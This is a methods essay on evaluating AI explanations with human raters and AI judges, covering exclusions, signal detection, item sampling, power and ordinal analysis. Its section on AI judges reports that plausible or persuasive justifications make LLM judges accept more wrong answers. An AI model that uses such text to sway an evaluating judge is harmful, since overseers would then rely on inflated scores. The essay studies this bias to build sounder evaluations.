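Who gets excluded can also depend on the answers being measured. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Mechanical Turk respondents rated it 2.33 on average, against 0.86 for people tested in person. Excluding everyone who failed a test for AI use lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22. The researchers take this as a sign that AI responses had distorted the result. But people who use AI to fill in surveys presumably find it more acceptable, so the average would have fallen even if every excluded answer had been a real person's opinion. Researchers shouldn't exclude raters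 for disagreeing with the majority either, since the dissenters may be the ones who noticed that a fluent explanation was false.

Choosing people beforehand avoids most of these problems. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, recommend a preliminary study that anyone can join, followed by a main study open only to those who gave good data. This costs more and may leave out people whose difficulties a designer would want to know about. It is particularly well suited to preventing AI use, because so few workers account for most of it. The risk of losing payment doesn't currently deter them. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, researchers approved 99.6% of the submissions made with AI help, including all 60 with a known payment decision where the instructions had clearly forbidden AI.

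### The case for AI judges

If participants may be passing the work to AI anyway, researchers could use an AI model directly. An AI judge scores explanations or answers, and an AI simulator uses an explanation to predict another model's output, in place of a person.

Human judgement is expensive. The teachers who compared human and GPT-2 stories earned at least $28 an hour and took up to five hours to judge 200 stories, so each teacher cost about 70 cents per story. One of Rilla and colleagues' agents completed a survey for four cents, while their human participants received £0.75. AI judges also apply the same instructions to every item and don't get tired, though some reverse their choice when asked the same question twice.

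AI models can agree well with people when the question is about something anyone can see in the material. Sehgal and colleagues had more conversations than a research team could read by hand, so they used an AI model to decide whether ChatGPT had helped with a submission. Its decisions agreed with human labels with a kappa of .76 on 100 submissions. Velutharambath and colleagues asked a model to find themes in 127 written comments. Its list largely overlapped with the 26 themes two researchers had found and added two worth keeping, but it also split single themes into many near-duplicates. Paulo and Belrose compared AI and human results on finding the text that doesn't fit a feature of a language model, and the rank correlation of 0.83 is also encouraging.

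An AI judge is a natural substitute for people who only supply facts, such as whether a photograph shows a dog. Replacing people is much riskier when the study measures how an explanation affects them, because they are then the subject of the study.

### How plausible explanations affect AI judges

Cai and colleagues tested this risk with 14 AI judges of answers about images, varying only the explanation while keeping the image and answer the same. Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers. That rate fell by 12.7 percentage points when they saw a plain justification and by 13.8 points when they saw a chain of thought.

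The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, and signal detection theory shows what this means. A hit is now accepting a correct answer, and a false alarm is accepting a wrong one. The last two columns of the table apply the formulas for sensitivity and criterion to the average rates:

| What the judge saw | Rejected wrong answers | Rejected correct answers | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
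| Answer only | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Answer and plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |
| Answer and chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.62 | −0.88 |

The criterion moved a long way towards acceptance, while sensitivity barely changed. Cai and colleagues found much the same when they calculated both measures for each judge and then averaged them. The criterion fell by 0.39 and 0.45, and the small rise in sensitivity could be due to chance. The share of correct verdicts barely reflects this shift. It fell by less than 2 percentage points, because accepting more correct answers offset most of the errors from accepting more wrong ones.

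In two controls, generic text in the form of an explanation made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. So the leniency came from text that supported the particular answer, and a control group with empty explanations wouldn't have revealed it. Arguments written to persuade, using 41 different techniques, made the judges no more lenient than plain justifications did. The effect was almost the same when another company's model wrote the justifications (12.4 points instead of 12.7).

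The effect was strongest in open models, at about 20 points. Two of the six commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although Luna became more lenient on a second set of images. Better judges may therefore resist the effect, but knowing the subject isn't enough. On easy questions that the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations still lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

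Here the judges could check the answer against the image. A judge that scores an explanation of a model's computation usually has nothing comparable to check it against, so it may rely even more on how the text reads. Replacing people with AI judges may therefore make a study cheaper without removing the bias towards plausible text.

### Simulators that don't need the explanation

Prediction tasks don't ask for a verdict, but an AI model can predict some of a classifier's mistakes without seeing an explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. As in Hase and Bansal's tests, the classifiers were right on half of the items, so always giving the true label would score 50%. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% when they knew only the task and the class names, so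 they must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Texts that mislead a classifier probably often mislead a language model in the same way. Balancing right and wrong outputs is therefore a weaker safeguard with AI raters than with people who guess the true label, against whom it works well.

Explanations usually added little to these scores, even when they differed greatly in quality. One classifier sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons. One explanation method described what the classifier had learned about dentists with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor". The simulator averaged 71.2% with either method. Explicitly telling the simulators to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

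Hiding the class names stops a simulator from solving the task directly, because the label "Class 0" doesn't show that the class is surgeon. But an explanation can then score well just by revealing the name. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that linked "Class 0" to the concept "surgeon" and deliberately described nothing about how the classifier worked. It scored higher than every real concept-based method.

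The explanations helped most when the simulators had to tell similar emotions apart, such as anger and annoyance, perhaps because they were worse at this unaided. Poché and colleagues recommend difficult or unfamiliar tasks, several different simulators, and a comparison with an explanation that only leaks the label. A false explanation would also be a useful test. If the simulator's predictions stay the same, it isn't using the explanations, and the score can't show whether they are accurate. The largest simulator had 15 billion parameters, and none reasoned before answering. Stronger models may follow explanations better, but they will also solve the tasks better without them.

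### Checking an AI judge against people

The best test of an AI judge is the same one that suits a human rater. The judge rates true and false explanations, with polish balanced between the two kinds, and the researcher records how often it accepts each kind. People should judge the same items so that the researcher can see whether the AI judge has higher sensitivity than people, a more lenient criterion, or both.

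For questions with no right answer, such as whether an explanation is clear, people's judgments are the standard, and the researcher has to allow for their disagreement. Suppose one person's ratings have a reliability of .33, and the average of ten people's ratings has a reliability of .83. A judge that matched the true consensus perfectly would then correlate √.83, or .91, with that average. If an AI judge correlates .60 with the average, its correlation with the true consensus is about .60/.91, or .66. One person's ratings correlate √.33, or .57, with the true consensus, so the AI judge matches it better than one person does.

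But a high correlation can come from a shared bias. In the forecasting tournament, a program that only counted words would have predicted people's ratings about as well as this AI judge does. Correlation also doesn't show whether the AI judge is more lenient than people. A researcher should check that the AI judge still agrees with people among explanations of similar length, and compare its average score with theirs for each explanation method.

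It isn't necessary to choose between people and AI. Oikarinen and colleagues used an AI model to choose which photographs people should see, and an AI judge's scores can save human effort in a similar way:

corrected average = AI average on all items + average of (human score − AI score) on a random sample

Suppose an AI judge gives 10,000 explanations an average of 5.2. On a random sample of 200, it averages 5.3 and people average 4.6, so the corrected average is 5.2 − 0.7 = 4.5. If the differences between human and AI scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, and human scores alone have one of 1.5, the corrected average is about as precise as an average of 450 human scores. If the AI judge is poor, the differences vary more and the gain in precision disappears, but the corrected average still estimates what people would give on average, including any bias they share. When researchers compare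 several methods, they need a separate human-scored sample for each one, because the AI judge may favour one of them more than people do.

A correction that works for one AI judge may not work for another. When Cai and colleagues told their judges to decide conservatively, one model's rejection of wrong answers rose by 22.7 points and another's fell by 1 point. Each new model or prompt therefore needs to be compared with people again.

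## How is a sound study put together?

Suppose a team has two methods, A and B, for explaining a classifier that labels hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Each method produces a short paragraph about why a review got its label. The team wants to know which method describes the classifier more accurately.

Asking people which explanations they prefer wouldn't establish which are accurate. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), participants compared two ways of explaining how a system identifies fake reviews, and they preferred a language model's prose to highlighted words on all six qualities the researchers asked about. But prose and highlights differ in so many ways that this preference is hardly evidence about accuracy.

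### The claim and the task

The study needs a more specific claim than "Method A is better." For example, it could test whether people who read A's explanation of a review correctly predict how the classifier responds to a change in that review more often than people who read B's. This claim is about what would change the classifier's output, so the study won't show whether either method describes the classifier's internal steps. The team also limits the claim to adults without technical training and the kinds of reviews the classifier normally handles, and decides that a difference of less than 5 percentage points would be too small to matter.

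Each item shows a review, its label, an explanation, and the same review with one phrase deleted. The rater predicts whether the deletion raised or lowered the classifier's confidence that the review is fake. The team gets the correct answer by running the classifier on both versions. This question works even when the classifier's confidence is so high that no single deletion would change the label. The rater then scores how much of the reason for the label the explanation gives, from 1 (none of it) to 7 (all of it).

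Hotel reviews suit the task because people are poor at spotting fakes, so they have to rely mostly on the explanation. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) applies the same principle, that participants should know enough to understand an explanation but not enough to check the answer themselves. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, went further and had people predict how a simulated AI classified artificial time series, where neither expertise nor intuition could help.

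### Items from the full range of cases

The team draws 160 reviews at random, with equal numbers from each label and from each level of the classifier's confidence. The classifier is wrong on half of the reviews and raters can't skip any, as in Hase and Bansal's experiment, which combined the four main controls for prediction tasks.

A program then deletes the phrases in each review one at a time and records how the classifier's confidence changes. From the phrases that make a noticeable difference, it randomly picks one that pushes the classifier towards "fake" and one that pushes it towards "genuine". The raters see one of these two deleted, chosen at random. The team does all this before reading any explanations, to avoid unintentionally favouring one method.

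Choosing items by hand can change the result. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment on how explanations affect people's reliance on AI answers. The researchers wanted questions that people couldn't answer from memory, so they piloted 32 and kept the 12 that fewer than half of participants got right. In the main experiment, people who saw only the AI's answer agreed with it 78% of the time when it was wrong and 67% when it was right, which the researchers attribute to their choice of difficult questions. Their results are therefore most informative about questions where intuition misleads people.

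A study that uses only a few items can give a misleading result, even if nobody picks them by hand. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), explanations on average helped people predict an image classifier's mistakes, but on 33 of the 89 images they made people's answers match the classifier less well. A study with only five of the 89 images could have found either that explanations help or that they hurt.

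### Varying accuracy and polish separately

Before comparing A with B, the team needs to know what its measures respond to. It writes its own explanations of the same reviews in four versions, so that accuracy and polish vary independently. Suppose the average ratings are:

| | Polished | Plain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.8 | 4.9 | 5.35 |
| False | 5.5 | 4.6 | 5.05 |
| Average | 5.65 | 4.75 | |

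Accuracy adds 5.35 − 5.05 = 0.3 points and polish adds 5.65 − 4.75 = 0.9. Raters notice accuracy, but polish raises their ratings three times as much. If method A wrote smooth falsehoods and method B wrote clumsy truths, A would score 5.5 and B would score 4.9. With these results, the team can't treat a difference in ratings between A and B as a difference in accuracy.

The same four versions also show whether the prediction task does any better:

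| Correct predictions | Polished | Plain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 78% | 74% | 76% |
| False | 34% | 38% | 36% |
| Average | 56% | 56% | |

Here accuracy adds 40 percentage points to the score, and polish adds nothing on average. But polish raises the score by 4 points when the explanation is accurate and lowers it by 4 when it is false, presumably because people are more willing to follow a well-written explanation. Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of one factor depends on the other. Researchers who tested only accurate explanations would have concluded that polish helps people understand the classifier.

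The ratings in these tables are invented, but the experiment on reliance produced a more extreme pattern. It varied whether the AI's answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, and people rated on a seven-point scale how well the response justified its answer. In responses without sources, right answers averaged 5.52 with an explanation and 2.58 without one, while wrong answers averaged 5.51 and 2.81. Adding an explanation raised the average rating by about 2.8 points, but being right did not raise it.

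### False explanations that match the true ones

For the comparison to be fair, the false explanations must differ from the accurate ones only in accuracy. For this classifier, the team can create the false version by swapping the two phrases. If "my family" pushes the classifier towards "fake" and "the lift was slow" pushes it towards "genuine", the false version attributes each effect to the other phrase. Both versions then have the same words, length and tone.

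Other kinds of explanation need other techniques. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) inserted errors into correct solutions to maths problems, leaving the rest of each solution unchanged. In the experiment on reliance, the researchers used the same wording to ask ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and why the wrong answer was correct. They limited each reply to one paragraph of at most 180 words.

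That wasn't quite enough, because three of the 12 explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. None of the explanations of right answers had this fault. People answered more accurately when an explanation contradicted itself, so part of their success came from a clue that a better-made false explanation wouldn't contain.

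To check the match, the team shows some people both versions of each explanation without the review and asks which is true. They should be right about half the time. With 400 answers, the margin of error is about 5 points, so 52% would be reassuring but 60% would not. People will mostly pick the true version for some reviews, because it fits their ideas about fake reviews, and the false version for others. The team should keep equal numbers of both kinds. If it kept only reviews where the truth sounds sensible, people could succeed by choosing what sounds sensible, and a method would get no credit for reporting something odd but true, as LIME did with "Posting" and "Host".

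An editor or an AI model can polish the plain versions but must keep them the same length, since length alone can raise ratings. Someone who hasn't seen the originals then lists what each version claims about each phrase, to catch any changes in content. Another group rates how easy the versions are to read. Polished versions should score clearly higher than plain ones, and true and false versions should score about the same.

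Testing people with entirely false explanations is a coarse check, because real methods are more often partly wrong. Baer and colleagues showed 200 people highlighted regions that overlapped 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the region the simulated AI had used. People predicted its decisions less well at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison of 85% with 100% was inconclusive. People's own ratings correlated with their success only when the explanations were fully correct. So a task that can detect entirely false explanations may still miss a modest difference between A and B.

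### A group without explanations

Some raters make the same predictions without an explanation, as a baseline. If they score 55%, raters given accurate explanations should score well above that, and raters given false ones well below. If all three scores are close together, researchers can't use the task to tell accurate explanations from false ones.

The no-explanation group is much less useful for ratings, where the false, polished version is a tougher comparison. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will satisfy people more than no explanation, so beating no explanation proves little. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Quality Without Usefulness*, which used language models in place of human readers of energy forecasts. Explanations raised the models' stated confidence, and a control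 with uninformative explanations indicated that the presence of text mattered more than its content.

### Assignment and order

Each rater sees 20 reviews, ten with A's explanation and ten with B's. Half the raters see a given review with A and the other half see it with B, so neither method gets the easier reviews. Nobody sees a review twice, and each rater sees the reviews in a new random order. Because each rater judges both methods, differences between raters in skill or leniency largely cancel out.

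The team randomly assigns other raters from the same pool to its own four versions and the no-explanation items. These raters see four reviews in each of the five conditions. The team keeps the two groups separate because people who notice several false explanations may stop trusting all of them, including those by A and B. It can check for this loss of trust by comparing answers from early and late in the session. It also withholds the right answers until the end, so that raters don't learn from feedback how the classifier behaves, and then tells them that some explanations were false.

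Giving each person only one kind of explanation avoids such carry-over altogether but requires a larger sample. Zimmermann and colleagues used this design when they tested images that explain units, partly so that later researchers could add new kinds of image to the comparison.

### The pilot

A pilot with perhaps 30 people shows whether raters understand the instructions, how long the task takes and whether the catch trials are as obvious as the team thinks. If nearly everyone predicts correctly with either method, the items are too easy to reveal a difference. The team can then choose less obvious phrases, as long as it uses the same rule to choose them in all reviews.

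A pilot can also give rough estimates of how much results vary between raters and between reviews, but it is a poor guide to the difference between A and B. If 30 people happen to do 15 points better with A, the true difference could easily be 3 points, and a study planned to detect a 15-point difference would be far too small. The team should plan for the smallest difference it cares about, which is 5 points.

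### Reviews are a sample too

The reviews, like the raters, are a sample. Clark warned language researchers in 1973 that results from one set of words may not hold for others. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) showed that most psychologists still ignored the problem. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) points out that it applies even if a researcher picks the items deliberately, because the researcher could have picked others.

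Suppose every rater sees every review. The variance of the measured difference between A and B is then

variance = item variance/*I* + rater variance/*R* + residual/(*I* × *R*)

where *I* is the number of reviews and *R* the number of raters. As in generalizability theory, item variance reflects how much A's true advantage differs between reviews, and rater variance how much it differs between people. The residual is the remaining noise. The standard error is the square root of the total.

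This example uses values of .04, .01 and .4, with scores as proportions of correct predictions. An item variance of .04 means that A's advantage typically varies by 20 percentage points between reviews. The last column shows the approximate true difference that the study has an 80% chance of finding, which is 2.8 standard errors.

| Reviews | Raters | Reviews per rater | Standard error | Detectable difference |
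|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 20 | .046 | 13 points |
| 20 | 400 | 20 | .046 | 13 points |
| 40 | 200 | 40 | .033 | 9 points |
| 160, in eight sets | 200 | 20 | .020 | 6 points |

Doubling the raters barely changes the standard error, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from having only 20 reviews. Even with unlimited raters, the standard error would stay at .045. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) shows that a small number of items limits power, the probability of finding a real effect, no matter how many raters there are.

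The design in the last row collects no more answers than the one in the first, but it gives each of eight groups of 25 raters a different set of 20 reviews, so the item term shrinks to .04/160. Judd and colleagues recommend using different sets when each answer takes effort. Zimmermann and colleagues used ten sets of images in each condition, and Arora and colleagues split participants in their hotel review study into five groups with different test reviews.

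These figures assume that each rater sees every review with both explanations. In this study, each rater sees only one of the two, which doubles the residual term. The first standard error rises only to .047 and the last to .022, so the study can detect a difference of about 6 points. To detect 5 points reliably, the team would need more reviews and probably more raters.

Ignoring the variation between reviews is worse than having low power. Suppose A and B are equally good over all possible reviews. A researcher who averages each person's answers over the same 20 reviews and runs an ordinary t-test would calculate a standard error of about .012 instead of .046. The researcher would then find a significant difference about 60% of the time instead of 5%. With 2,000 raters, this would rise to about 87%. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson likewise found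 in simulations that such tests can have at least ten times the intended error rate.

Adding more items doesn't fix badly chosen ones. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objects that advice to use many items neglects how researchers choose them. It argues that researchers should first look for items that produce the effect for the reason the hypothesis gives. Matching the true and false explanations helps with this. But the quality and number of items are hard to separate in practice, since one badly matched pair matters less among 160 pairs than among four. Wells and Windschitl make the related point in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that too few items can leave researchers unsure what they have manipulated.

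### How often studies are too small

Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies of AI explanations and found that 88% did not justify their sample size. Among the 126 purely quantitative studies, 88% reported no power analysis, which is a calculation of the sample needed to detect a given effect. Two thirds of all the papers still drew conclusions about people or users in general. In healthcare, studies averaged 34.5 participants, and 21 of the purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer, according to *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025).

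*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined human ratings of computer-written text in papers from a leading conference. In 69% of the experiments, people judged 100 items or fewer, and 57% collected three ratings per item. Simulations with realistic variation between raters and items showed that three workers and 100 items are usually too few to detect a difference smaller than a fifth of the scale, or 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 7. A typical study would therefore probably miss both the 0.3-point effect of accuracy and the 0.9-point effect of polish.

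*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) notes that help from an AI may change people's performance by as little as 0.07 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that small by comparing two separate groups would take about 3,200 people in each, even if items didn't vary.

A power analysis that counts only people can also make a study look better powered than it is. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) assumed a medium effect, calculated that it needed 318 participants for six conditions, and recruited 320. Most studies do less, but the calculation left out how many items each person saw and how much the items differed. A simulation accounts for both. The team generates data with a 5-point difference and the variances from the pilot, analyses them as it plans to analyse the real data, and repeats this a thousand times. The power is the share of runs that give a significant result.

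### Preregistration

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting data. It stops researchers from trying several analyses and reporting only the one that worked. The plan for this study would specify correct predictions as the main outcome and A against B as the main comparison. It would also set the number of raters and reviews, the rules for excluding people, the statistical model and the 5-point threshold.

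The experiment on reliance is a good model. Its researchers committed to at least 300 usable participants, a number they chose using a simulation-based power analysis of pilot data. They also committed to excluding anyone who finished in under five minutes, scored below 80% on an attention check, or wrote something off topic. They recruited 320 people and excluded 12.

A plan can also keep side questions from taking participants away from the main comparison. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), researchers working with factory staff and radiologists decided in advance not to test whether people did better with explainable AI than with no AI. That left more participants for comparing AI with and without explanations. Dropping the test after seeing the results would have looked suspicious.

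### Analysing the predictions

The classifier supplies the right answers, so the team doesn't need a noise model to infer them. It does need an analysis that treats both raters and reviews as samples. A mixed-effects model combines the effects the team wants to estimate with the random variation between people and items:

log-odds of a correct prediction = average + effect of method + rater's skill + review's ease + rater's own method effect + review's own method effect

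The last two terms, called random slopes, allow the advantage of A to vary from person to person and from review to review. If the team leaves out the slope for reviews, the model will treat that advantage as the same on every review, and the result will look more certain than it is.

Published studies often don't account for the possibility that an explanation helps more on some questions than on others. The statistical model in the experiment on reliance accounted for differences in difficulty among its 12 questions, but not for differences in how much an explanation helped. The effect on ratings was so large that it would surely survive a stricter analysis. The smaller effects on people's answers are less certain than the reported p-values suggest, even with 308 participants.

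### Analysing the ratings

Ratings from 1 to 7 are ordinal, which means a 6 is higher than a 5, but the step from 5 to 6 may not equal the step from 3 to 4. Most researchers average them even though averaging assumes equal steps. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites a count in which 68 of 85 papers on computer-written text treated such ratings as evenly spaced.

An ordinal model assumes that each rater has an impression of quality on a continuous scale, and that six thresholds divide this scale into seven ratings:

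P(rating is *k* or lower) = Φ(threshold *k* − quality)

As before, Φ turns a position on a bell curve into a proportion. Quality is the sum of the effects of accuracy and polish, plus terms for raters and reviews like those in the model of predictions. The computer estimates the thresholds from the data.

The choice of model can change the conclusion of a two-by-two study. Suppose accuracy adds 0.5 to the impression of quality and polish adds 1.5, with no interaction. If the thresholds lie at −1.5, −0.9, −0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5, and a plain false explanation has a quality of 0, the average ratings will be:

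| | Polished | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 6.50 | 4.77 |
| False | 6.07 | 4.00 |
| Gap | 0.43 | 0.77 |

The polished explanations are rated near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for accuracy to raise their ratings. A researcher who compares averages would therefore wrongly conclude that polish makes people less sensitive to accuracy. An ordinal model would estimate the same effect of accuracy in both columns.

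Ordinal models also make better use of small samples. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, simulated comparisons of two text-writing systems. An ordinal model with 50 items detected real differences about as often as a conventional model with 100. The simulated data came from an ordinal model, which favored the ordinal analysis, but that assumption is more realistic than assuming that ratings are evenly spaced.

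### Several comparisons at once

If a study tests six independent outcomes at the usual 5% level and there are no real effects, it has a 26% chance of at least one significant result. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* applied it to six ratings, and all six were significant at the stricter level of about 0.8%. But the paper also reports that the six scales were hard to tell apart statistically, so the results may be closer to repeated measurements of one general preference.

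Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni's and can detect more effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. For example, p-values of .010, .020 and .040 all pass Holm's thresholds of .017, .025 and .050, but only the first passes Bonferroni's, which is .017 for every test.

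The team doesn't need to correct its main comparison for multiple testing, because there is only one and the plan names it in advance. The tests of how accuracy and polish affect ratings address a separate question about the measures, and the team can correct those as a group.

### Showing that there is no difference

If people predict 1 point better with A and the difference isn't significant, the study hasn't shown that the methods are equally good. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains that a claim of no meaningful difference needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter. The researcher has to decide how large a difference matters before seeing the data.

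The team calculates a 90% confidence interval and checks whether it lies entirely between −5 and +5 points. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure uses two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each limit. With 160 reviews and a standard error of .022, the interval runs from −2.7 to 4.7, so the methods are equivalent for the team's purposes. With 20 reviews and a standard error of .047, it runs from −6.7 to 8.7, so the result is inconclusive.

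*Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News* (2024) tested for equivalence with a limit of 0.20 points on five-point scales. Articles written with AI help and articles written by people differed by only 0.014 points in credibility and 0.010 in readers' interest in reading more such news. The credibility ratings qualified as equivalent because the standard error of the difference was only 0.060. Interest in reading more narrowly failed the test despite the smaller difference, because its standard error was 0.124 and its confidence interval ran from −0.19 to 0.21.

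Lukassen and colleagues used a Bayesian version of this test. To call an effect negligible, they required 95% of its probability to lie within about 5 percentage points of zero. When language models judged how accurate a forecast was, only 35% of the probability for the effect of the full set of explanatory material lay in that range. This result is better described as undecided, although the paper concludes that explanations didn't improve accuracy.

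Showing equivalence takes a larger sample than most researchers expect. Even if A and B were exactly equal, the study with 160 reviews and 200 raters would have only about a 45% chance of showing it. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 240 reviews and 400 raters.
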